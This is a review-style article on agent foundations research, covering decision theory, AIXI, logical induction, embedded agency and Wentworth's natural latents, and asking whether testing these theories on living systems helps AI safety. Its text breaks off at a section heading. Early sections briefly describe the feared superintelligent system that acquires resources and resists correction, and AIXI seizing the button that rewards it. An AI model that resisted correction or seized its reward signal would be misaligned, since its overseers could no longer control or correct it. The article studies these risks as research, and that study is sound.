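# Agent foundations outside alignment: uses in biology and capability research, and whether they help AI safety

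## What agent foundations studies and what would count as transfer

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what agents are and how they reason and choose. An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. People and chess programs are agents by this definition, but whether bacteria are is disputed. The field grew out of work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. People who study living systems have since used some of its tools, as have people who do capability research, meaning research that results in AI that can do more, whatever the motive. Some agent foundations researchers have also moved into biology. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether any of this work makes it safer.

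### Origins and present scope

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drew up the original programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worried that a system far smarter than its makers would have reasons, under almost any goal, to acquire resources and resist correction. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers fix their mistakes. They chose six topics: world models for an agent that is part of the world, decision theory, uncertainty about logic, trust in smarter successors, tolerance of programmers' errors, and value learning.

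Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as their example of a useful theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should be trusted. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable theory of general intelligence before anyone built generally intelligent machines.

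MIRI renamed the agenda "agent foundations" a little later to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting, according to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). If Issawiki's undated page *Agent foundations* is correct, the phrase at first referred to all of MIRI's work.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) then rearranged most of the same problems around a single puzzle: how an agent can reason and act when it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant likened the work to science rather than engineering, because it starts from confusion instead of working backwards from the requirements of a particular system. They feared that the builders of a future AI would be working with the wrong basic concepts, not that the AI would fail for lack of a theorem. Their framing makes the problems relevant to many fields besides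 AI alignment, because the question is now how anything made of atoms can have goals and act on them, rather than what one must know to align an AI.

The field's scope is now wider still. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts as agent foundations any attempt to develop clear concepts and formal definitions of agency, optimisation, decision-making and abstraction. Researchers hope to understand what alignment means for any agent, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. A neighbouring line of work studies natural latents, which are summary variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and can be recovered from each part. Much of this research appears on the forum LessWrong, where posts tagged *Agent Foundations* range from infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part) to theorems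 from control theory and the question of whether the market's invisible hand is an agent. The tag is only a loose guide to the field, since it also includes a post about customer-service chatbots.

The field is small despite its breadth. Arb Research names eight people under agent foundations but doesn't estimate the number of staff. For related work, it estimates 1 to 10 full-time equivalents on agents that preserve their goals while modifying themselves, 1 to 10 on natural abstractions, and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism. The total is between 5 and 23, with some people appearing twice. Arb Research estimates over 500 for the ordinary work of adjusting language models to behave as intended. It spent about two hours on each entry, so only the orders of magnitude deserve much trust.

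The field has also become less tied to one institution. Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. By February 2026, LessWrong had posts about talks by fellows of the Dovetail fellowship and plans for a 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, which had also hosted one in 2025.

### Four problems for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant start from a man playing a video game, who interacts with it only by pressing buttons and watching a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. Real agents, by contrast, have no fixed border with the world, are smaller than it, can alter themselves, and are made of the same stuff as everything around them. These differences create four problems, though Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four are aspects of one.

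The first topic is decision-making. An agent that knows its own program and is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill may be able to work out which it will take. It then has no clear way to define what would happen if it took the other, because in ordinary probability theory, conditioning on an act of probability zero means dividing zero by zero. Using formal logic instead can lead an agent to take the smaller bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what each bill would pay. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise it takes the ten. The problem comes from the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If the program found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic a conditional whose "if" part is false counts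 as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "a proof of P would make P true" can also prove P. So, given enough time, the program finds a proof of the sentence and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant are interested in this case because people easily choose the $10 bill, but attempts to formalize how they do it keep running into similar problems. They do not expect real machines to choose the wrong bill.

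World models raise a different difficulty because an embedded agent's beliefs can influence the things they are about. The agent is then like someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate. The agent is also too small to hold a full description of the world, so the truth is not among the hypotheses it can consider, but many of the standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that it is. One partial remedy is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

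Robust delegation is the problem of creating a successor agent that will pursue its creator's goals once the creator no longer controls its decisions. When the successor is an AI, it is also much more intelligent than its creator, who cannot foresee its choices or fully specify what it should want. A proxy for those goals, such as a score, tends to diverge from them when something optimizes hard for the score, an effect called Goodhart's law. An agent that improves itself faces the same problem, with its later self as the successor.

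Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within an agent. An agent that builds houses might set up a part of itself to deal with the stairs, and if that part cares only about stairs, its plans will be bad for the house. Such a part can also arise without anyone intending it, when a powerful search through a large space of possible programs finds one that has its own aims and does well on the search's test for its own reasons. Demski and Garrabrant's biological example is natural selection, which favours reproduction but produced creatures that want many other things. Some of those creatures have come to understand evolution and at times manipulate it.

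### Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Of the topics in agent foundations, decision theory has the longest history outside the field and is the one where a worked example helps most. Under all three main theories, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the difference as follows:

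In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an act by imagining that only the act and its effects change. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats the act as evidence and evaluates it by how good the world probably is, given that the agent has acted this way. In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in more than one place. It imagines the procedure giving a different answer everywhere it runs, including inside an accurate prediction of the agent.

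The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

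For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it is not:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking one box. CDT treats the prediction as already made, so the opaque box is full with some probability *p* that the choice cannot affect. One box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is more whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends taking both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT's followers usually get $1,000. FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but for a different reason. If the agent's procedure had output "both", the predictor's model of that procedure would very probably have output "both" as well.

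A second case separates FDT from EDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining wouldn't prevent the cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning. In a third case, two perfect psychological twins in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays each $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

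| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | abstains | smokes |
| Twins | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Both sides agree that one-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem richer. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, so ending up poorer doesn't count against a reasoner. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays people for what they choose, regardless of how they choose it, and they consider that a fair test. The dispute is over whether average winnings are the right measure of a decision theory, which more calculation won't settle.

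To apply FDT, someone must already know which things in the world depend on the output of the agent's procedure. This gap matters more for the theory's use outside alignment. Established methods can infer ordinary causal dependence from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for this looser kind of dependence, and they thought this was perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Soares and Fallenstein had already raised two difficult cases, in which the other agent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or does the same thing only 98% of the time. Anyone who wants to treat two organisms as twins in this sense first has to decide how to handle such cases.

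### AIXI and logical induction

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. At step *k* it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right, where the last sum runs over every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, would produce a particular history of observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more. The rest of the formula averages over what the agent might see up to a final step *m* and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable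 environment, but no computer can run it, and like the man at the video game, it is not part of the worlds it considers. If a human rewards it by pressing a button, it will do best by seizing the button. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI partly as a foil and partly as a standard, since they would like to understand embedded agents as well as they understand AIXI. Research on it continues, and Arb Research's list for 2025 includes a paper by Cole Wyeth and Hutter on how such agents fail when embedded.

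Logical induction deals with uncertainty about facts that logic already settles. Someone who knows how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π may still have no idea what it is. Standard probability theory rules out this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every logical consequence of a belief as of the belief itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The criterion is, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for digit after digit, a trader could keep selling and profit without limit. The price therefore has to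 fall towards 10 cents, which is the right price if nobody can predict the digits better than chance. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that it also comes to trust its own future beliefs without paradox. They describe the algorithm as impractical. It wastes computing power, it makes no decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

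It is unsettled whether ideals of this sort can teach us about real agents. In a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, part of the embedded agency work published online, one reader argued that they can't. In such theories the agent searches through all practical strategies and follows the best, but that search is not itself a practical strategy. Similarly, a strong chess player may play much like someone who consults every living player and weights their advice by past results, without actually doing so. Another commenter pointed out that a full search of the chess tree is just as impossible, yet cutting it off after a few moves and estimating the position gives a decent program. The first replied that the same ideal can be approximated in many ways, some of which work well and others badly, and the ideal does not explain which ones work. The first commenter seems right that such ideals don't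 explain how real agents succeed, though the second seems right that they can help people invent new methods, since the chess tree did lead to working programs. The exchange is relevant to biology because every agent there is a bounded strategy and researchers cannot inspect the ideal.

### Grades of transfer

People mean quite different things when they say that agent foundations "applies" to another field. In the weakest sense, the other field borrows a concept. For example, a cancer researcher might describe a tumour as a failure of subsystem alignment, in which cells pursue their own growth at the body's expense, like the part of the builder that cares only about stairs. The description may be apt and may prompt a useful experiment. But biologists already had the idea of competition between cells, and no observation of the tumour could show the description to be false.

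A theorem that holds in the new field is worth more because its premises can be checked. For example, a proof might show that any strong enough search over a rich enough space of designs yields parts with aims of their own. Demski and Garrabrant argue informally for this danger but do not prove it. If the cell lineages in a tissue satisfied the premises of such a proof, its conclusion would apply to them without further experiment. The difficulty is satisfying the premises. AIXI needs unlimited computation, the guarantees of logical induction hold in the limit, and FDT requires advance knowledge of who is running the same procedure. No organism or working AI system meets the first two conditions exactly. Applying these results therefore requires either proving a version that holds under approximation or showing that the approximation doesn't affect the conclusion in the case at hand.

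The highest grade of transfer requires agent foundations to yield a new prediction about the other field that its specialists would not have got from their own theories, and observation to confirm it. In the tumour example, this might be the cancer rate in a species that nobody had examined. Fitting results already in the literature does not meet this standard, because a flexible enough theory can usually fit them.

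To count as transfer, a concept, theorem or prediction should also be one that agent foundations supplied or substantially reworked. Much of the field's toolkit is older than the field or comes from outside it. Newcomb's problem dates from 1969, Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics, and Hutter published AIXI in 2000. A biologist who uses expected utility or causal graphs is drawing on economics and statistics. If biologists reach the same idea as agent foundations on their own, that is some evidence that the idea is sound, but it doesn't show that the field helped them.

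### Ways of helping safety

Success in another field is a separate matter from help with AI safety, and the help could come by three quite different routes.

The most direct way for this work to help AI safety is to solve part of alignment. For instance, engineers might be able to use a result about how bodies keep their cells cooperating to do the same for the parts of an AI system. This counts as transfer only if someone applies the result to alignment.

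Work in other fields could also test a theory that alignment needs. A general theory of agents ought to be true of organisms, which researchers can study now, unlike the superintelligent systems the theory is ultimately meant for. A failed test would be useful too. But a test helps alignment only if it can distinguish between rival theories and some alignment plan depends on the result.

The work could also help by making researchers more able or by delaying the arrival of dangerous systems. Neither requires ideas from agent foundations. For example, if biological research raised human intelligence, any benefit to AI safety would not depend on whether embedded agency is a useful idea. It is uncertain whether such research would work quickly enough, and whether the people it made more able would go on to build more capable AI.

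The grade of transfer does not determine whether a result helps alignment by one of these routes. A loose metaphor that brings a very good biologist into the field might help more than a confirmed prediction about bacteria, which might not help at all.

Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to tools useful for designing aligned systems "in particular (as opposed to intelligent systems in general)", because they feared that powerful AI might arrive long before the means to use it safely. This restriction is in tension with transfer, because a result that is true of bacteria, markets and neural networks alike is about agents in general, and people building more capable agents can use it too. A gain in AI capability from safety work is called spillover. Logical induction in its original form carries little risk of spillover because the algorithm is too inefficient for practical use.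 For the same reason, it is unlikely to be much use in another field until someone finds a version efficient enough to use.

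## The case for testing theories of agency on living systems

It may be too late to correct a theory of agents by the time anyone can check it on a superintelligent machine. Proof alone doesn't remove this danger, because a theorem can be valid even if its premises describe nothing that matters. Researchers can test such theories earlier on bacteria and markets, so some people regard the study of these systems as part of alignment research.

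John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works mainly on abstraction, has developed this view furthest. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he argued that people find good mathematical concepts by starting from an intuition about how something works, not by searching through every possible theorem, and that intuitions about agency have to come from real agents. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that powerful AI might be more like an ideal agent than like a bacterium. Wentworth replied that the ideal is a limit, which humans approach more closely than bacteria, and bacteria much more closely than rocks. In his view, if real agents don't fit the mathematics of the ideal, that is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. His reply assumes that all agents approach the same limit, which a theory of agency would have to establish.

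### A bacterium and a stock market

*E. coli* is a single-celled bacterium with about 4,400 genes. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of water containing *E. coli*, the bacteria soon gather around it. A cell this small gets very noisy readings of the sugar concentration, so it has to track them over time. Receptors on its surface respond to sugar, and a slower chemical process returns their signal to a baseline when the concentration stays constant. The signal therefore depends on whether the concentration is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises, but if it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

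Biologists describe the cell as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But the equations they work with describe concentrations of molecules and have no terms for beliefs or goals. Wentworth wants a method for inferring a cell's beliefs and goals from such equations. He hopes it would also work on neural networks, where engineers can read every number without learning what goal, if any, the network pursues.

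In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2023) describes taking a set of equations that researchers had developed from data on *E. coli*'s movement towards chemicals and searching it for a naive Bayes model, a very simple kind of belief in which one hidden cause accounts for several separate observations. The conditions for a match were linear and so easy to solve, but they constrained the solution too little, which made it extremely unstable. Wentworth concluded that his definition had missed something people rely on when they see a bacterium as an agent. One candidate is the requirement that the variables in an agent's model correspond to things in its surroundings.

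This is the sort of feedback that testing theories on living systems is supposed to provide, though the bacterium may not have been essential. Wentworth notes that Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has written about the same ambiguity in working out an agent's goals, and an invented example would probably have exposed it too.

Markets gave a clearer result. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that if nobody can make a sure profit by trading with a system, the system acts as though it maximises expected utility. Sure profits are very hard to extract from a financial market, so a market ought to have a utility function. Wentworth looked for one and found a result from economics that even ideal markets generally don't have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. They might now give up one Google share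 for one Apple share, or they might demand two Apple shares for it. The rate depends on which trades took them from 100 to 150, because some sequences leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple and others with people who like Google. The coherence theorems assume that preferences don't depend on this history.

The case is good evidence that studying real systems can expose a bad premise. But economists already had the result, so here economics helped agent foundations.

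### Selection theorems and modularity

Selection processes shaped bacteria, markets and trained neural networks. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed looking for theorems about what such processes produce. A selection theorem would show that, across a broad class of environments, selection favours agents with a particular structure, such as goals about whole histories of the world and not only its present state. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of the idea, gives the non-biological examples of a researcher who scraps some AI designs and keeps others, and of traders who thrive or go bankrupt. The coherence theorems are selection theorems, and according to *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, logical induction can also count as one.

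If such a theorem covers everything under selection pressure, testing it on organisms also provides evidence about AI. Wentworth's main biological example is modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. The AI Alignment Forum's *Biology* page lists his post *Evolution of Modularity* and a later one by Callum McDougall and two others on theories of modularity in the biological literature. Wentworth told AXRP that organisms are extremely modular and that Filan's own research had found something similar in neural networks. He would like a theorem on when and why selection produces modularity, but he doesn't think anyone has the right definition of it yet. A theorem built on a poor definition would need strong assumptions and reach only weak conclusions. Researchers usually measure modularity by drawing a network of connections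 and checking how well it splits into clusters, but Wentworth expects a better definition to be about the flow of information between parts.

Wentworth's confidence that evolved systems have an order people can understand comes from biology. As a student, he argued to a professor that biological systems would not be understandable, since organisms did not evolve to be understood. Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* changed his mind. Real networks of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) don't look random, even though mutations can easily make one factor regulate almost any other. Wentworth recalls that around 2014 or 2015 most people expected neural networks to be an inscrutable mess. Chris Olah, who had seen some systems biology, expected the opposite and went on to produce pictures of what individual artificial neurons respond to. If Wentworth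 is right that systems biology influenced Olah, evolved systems did provide a useful hint about trained ones, though the hint came from ordinary biology and involved no selection theorem.

The same pattern can also have different causes in living systems and neural networks. Charlie Steiner raised this possibility in a comment on Wentworth (2021), *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*. He took Wentworth's general argument to be that modules hide details and so allow smoother changes. Steiner thought the evolution of body plans might work the other way round, since it seems to favour arrangements in which a small mutation makes a large change that isn't automatically harmful, such as an extra body segment. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, so it isn't obvious that they would benefit from such arrangements. If Steiner is right, a theorem that explains modularity in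 animals might not explain it in neural networks.

### Natural latents

Anyone who claims that a molecule inside a bacterium represents the sugar outside must already have picked out sugar as a thing in the world. Wentworth had the same problem when he considered how to find a self-copying bacterium in a simulation of low-level physics. A copy need not match the original atom for atom, and he guessed that about 80% of the problem was defining "a copy of another thing". *The Plan* therefore treats abstraction as the main bottleneck in understanding agency. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind in the same world will come to use roughly the same concepts, including most human concepts.

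The way babies learn words gives some support for this. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into those that show an apple and those that don't, so no realistic number of examples could single out the right one. Yet a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, so it must have already divided the world into candidate things before hearing the word. Babies have similar brains, though, so this is weaker evidence about other kinds of minds.

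Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise account of which variables different minds should share. A latent is a variable that an observer uses to explain what it sees without observing the variable directly. Take two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

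$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for each } i$$

The first condition, mediation, requires that once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. The second, redundancy, requires that either part alone be enough to work out Λ. *H* is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one part, and ε is a small allowance for error (zero in the exact case). Together, the conditions make Λ a summary of exactly the information the two parts share.

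Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If the chance of heads is 0.6, each batch will typically have between 585 and 615 heads, so either batch alone gives the bias to within about 0.015. This property is called redundancy. Before anyone knows the bias, 600 heads in the first batch is a good reason to expect about 600 in the second. A second property, mediation, means that the first batch gives no further information about the second once the bias is known. If someone knows that the bias is 0.6, seeing 612 heads in the first batch would not change what they expect from the second.

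Batch size matters because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Three separate flips have no natural latent, as the earlier post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* explains.

Even with large batches, the fit is only approximate. If the bias is recorded to three decimal places, dozens of values are consistent with a single batch. Rounding to the nearest tenth usually makes it possible to determine the value from either batch, but the batches are then no longer independent given the rounded value, because 640 heads in the first is a reason to expect more than 600 in the second. No level of precision eliminates both errors.

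Wentworth and Lorell calculate with a coarser variable, the median flip, which is whichever side came up more often. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The medians are in much doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. The median isn't a natural latent, because it meets redundancy but not mediation: two batches that both came up mostly heads could both have 55% heads or both have 95%. The example illustrates the theorem the rest of the paper depends on, that any variable which meets mediation determines any variable which meets redundancy. This holds because information found in both parts must have passed through whatever connects them. In this example, the theorem implies that knowing the bias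 leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

This theorem leads to a result about translation between minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that makes the two parts independent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any such latent Bob uses must determine it. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent, since *X*₁ trivially meets mediation, or the whole of *X*₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

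For alignment, Alice might be a human and Bob an AI. If the human's concept is a natural latent and the two agree about the observations, the theorem would guarantee that the AI's variables contain the information in that concept. It would not guarantee that anyone could find that information inside the AI, and Wentworth and Lorell say much of this work would remain.

### The ideal gas and the Telephone Theorem

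Wentworth's standard physical example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, almost everything an observer knew about the individual molecules is useless for prediction. Only quantities that stay fixed still help, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The best forecast is then the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, which gives the spread of molecular speeds at a given temperature. Even a superintelligence could not do better if it had any uncertainty about the starting state.

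The energy of an isolated gas is a natural latent between its states at two well-separated times. Either state is enough to calculate the energy, and collisions have scrambled everything else that might connect the two. Near equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent between chunks of gas in different places. Any chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, chunks that are not too close together are nearly independent.

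Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is a general result about which information still matters far from its source. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours, so an influence has to pass through everything in between. If we draw nested shells around an event, information about the event can reach the outer shells only by crossing all the inner ones. If a little is lost at each crossing, eventually none is left, so in the limit, only information that passes from shell to shell with essentially no loss matters far away. Natural latents add a way to tell when the search for this information is complete. Information that travels far must be present in many places, and if a variable found in many places also makes those places independent of one another, it contains all the information that travelled far.

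The method also gives sensible answers in more complex cases. If a gas can exchange heat and molecules with its surroundings, the natural latent across its chunks is temperature, pressure and density together, the variables in the ideal gas law. If two such gases push against each other through a piston, they come to share a pressure but not necessarily a temperature, so pressure alone is the natural latent between them.

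Physicists knew all of this long ago, so the gas example isn't a new prediction. It is still a reasonable first check, because it shows that the definition picks out the right variables where everyone agrees what they are. Results on less familiar systems are mixed. In a discussion of *The Plan* (2022) that predates the work on natural latents, Wentworth reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. These attempts "basically did not work". A related calculation on a neural network that generates images worked quite well.

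### Two routes to a theory of abstraction

Wentworth plans to apply this work to alignment in two stages. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look among those concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's search for plans towards it. According to the December 2025 update, *The Plan* (2025), the plan has not changed much in several years, but the research has moved on from natural latents to working out what should come after them. The update describes two routes.

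Researchers taking the territory-first route look for properties of physical systems that make some summaries uniquely suitable for any observer. Collisions in a gas, for example, make its energy such a summary. Wentworth has spent most of the past few years on this route, and the work produced both the Telephone Theorem and natural latents. Natural latents may identify which variables belong in the laws of a circuit or a gas, but they give little information about what the laws are or how best to represent the variables. Wentworth also doesn't know why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, or how to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary.

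In the mind-first route, researchers would train several different networks on real-world data, look for regularities in how the networks represent it, and use these to infer which abstractions exist outside the networks. Ideally, they would learn how networks store structure without first having to know what structure there is. Wentworth considers this route much less developed than the other. He hopes the two will eventually meet in what he called, in 2023, a "grand theorem", which would show that certain structures inside any system under selection pressure come to match natural abstractions in its environment.

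Such a theorem would cover bacteria and brains as well as AI, but the 2025 update hardly mentions organisms and mostly uses gases, circuits and neural networks as examples. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell were testing ideas on simulated solid objects, simple models of magnets and chemical reactions, and an image generator. They spent far more time on theory than on any of these. In practice they check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems, though some of the questions and much of the early optimism came from biology.

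The plan's last step is also open to doubt. One commenter on the 2025 update argued that human values are spread through a person's habits, drives and principles, so there is no single place to insert a new goal. The commenter expected the same of AI. Another replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold, which suggests that at least their ability to plan can be directed at other goals. The first commenter accepted that this might work for ten minutes, but not for fifty years. If the first commenter is right, a successful theory of abstraction would still help people understand an AI, but it would not let them control it by inserting a new goal.

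### Starting from viruses and cells

A short forum post, *"Bottom-up" agent foundations*, proposes giving biology a much larger role in agent foundations. It was one answer to *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?*, a question prompted by the apparent end of MIRI's main line of research. The post argues that agent foundations has always started with highly idealised agents and tried to make them more realistic. Researchers could instead start by modelling the simplest optimising systems that exist, moving from viruses to cells, multicellular organisms and perhaps societies, before extending the theory to very powerful agents.

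This approach would have plenty of data at every stage and would study optimisation in the physical world from the start. The post concedes that much of the theory would not carry over to AI. Its one example of something that might carry over is the mechanisms bodies use to prevent cancer, which can be seen as a solution to subsystem alignment.

The proposal is a paragraph long and reports no results. Its weak point is the final step, which extends the theory from organisms to agents far more capable than any organism. A body can suppress cancer partly because a tumour doesn't understand the body's defences. A theory that fitted every species might still be useless for predicting the behaviour of a part that could understand those defences, and data from organisms could not reveal this.

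### Objections to the programme

Some readers think Wentworth is generalising from too few cases. A commenter on the 2025 update compared him to the philosophers whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few particulars to the most general principles instead of working up to them gradually. This commenter, who had studied how language works, thought that natural latents lump together very different things, such as a particular solid object and the category "tree". Another reader doubted that there is a single theory to find, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

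Wentworth partly answers this in his 2023 plan, where he argues that systems often look hopelessly complicated because people have described them in the wrong terms, and that gene networks looked that way until biologists found better ones. This is a reason to keep looking for simple structure in each system, but it doesn't show that one definition will fit them all. The 2025 update makes a fairly modest claim for natural latents, describing them as a first step with more work still to do.

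The definition already has trouble with everyday concepts. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that you can't tell from any single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant across the atoms. The reply was that this is an active research problem, and that one idea is to require only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. The simple version of that condition fails because of artificial counterexamples. Another reader objected that the account is circular, since it defines "dog" by what dogs have in common. The reply was that two equations can each define one unknown in terms of the other and still have only a few solutions. Clustering algorithms work this way, alternating between which points belong to a cluster and what the cluster is like. That seems to answer the circularity objection, but it leaves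 open who chooses the features to sort by. On that point, the reply relies on dogs forming a cluster under almost any choice of features.

A different worry is that the concepts that matter most for alignment may depend on the kind of mind. Energy may be the same for everyone, but the commenter who cited Bacon suspected that love, humour and perhaps consciousness are natural concepts for humans and much less so for AIs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* deals with a related objection about laws, which exist only because people agree on them. It argues that an alien could still discover the laws by watching enough police officers and courts, because the same laws are at work in all of them. An AI that models people could presumably discover love in the same way. But this doesn't answer the commenter's further point that how people's values will develop as they learn and reflect may depend on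 how human minds work. An AI could have an accurate concept of love without its own values developing as ours would.

Finally, organisms may be poor stand-ins for trained networks. Wentworth hopes to explain learning with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why some solutions are easier to learn than others. A commenter on the 2025 update objected that the theory's basic version describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of a network, whereas evolution and neural network training both search only near their current position. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. By the commenter's rough estimate, a local search would need a number of steps exponential in 1,000 to find it. If the parts are useful in chunks of 50 or fewer, the exponent falls to about 50.

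This objection partly supports testing on living systems, since it makes evolution a better model of training than the ideal learner is. But it also means that what a system develops depends on which intermediate steps were useful. The steps that were useful to an ancestor of *E. coli* may not resemble those that are useful to a network learning to predict text.

DragonGod, who reviewed *Selection Theorems* on LessWrong, called it the most promising approach in agent foundations but doubted that "agent" was the right category. The base versions of large language models, which only predict text, are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might not apply to them. DragonGod preferred theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces, whether or not it is an agent. The objection is weaker for models that developers have trained further to pursue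 tasks. But base models may be less like agents than a bacterium that swims towards sugar, which makes it less clear that studying the bacterium would help explain them.

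## The dispute over whether a theory of agents needs experiments

Wentworth checks his mathematics against real systems, but Alex Altair thinks agent foundations can do most of its work without experiments. Altair, who works in the field at the research group Dovetail, argued this in an August 2025 LessWrong post, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*.

### Altair's argument

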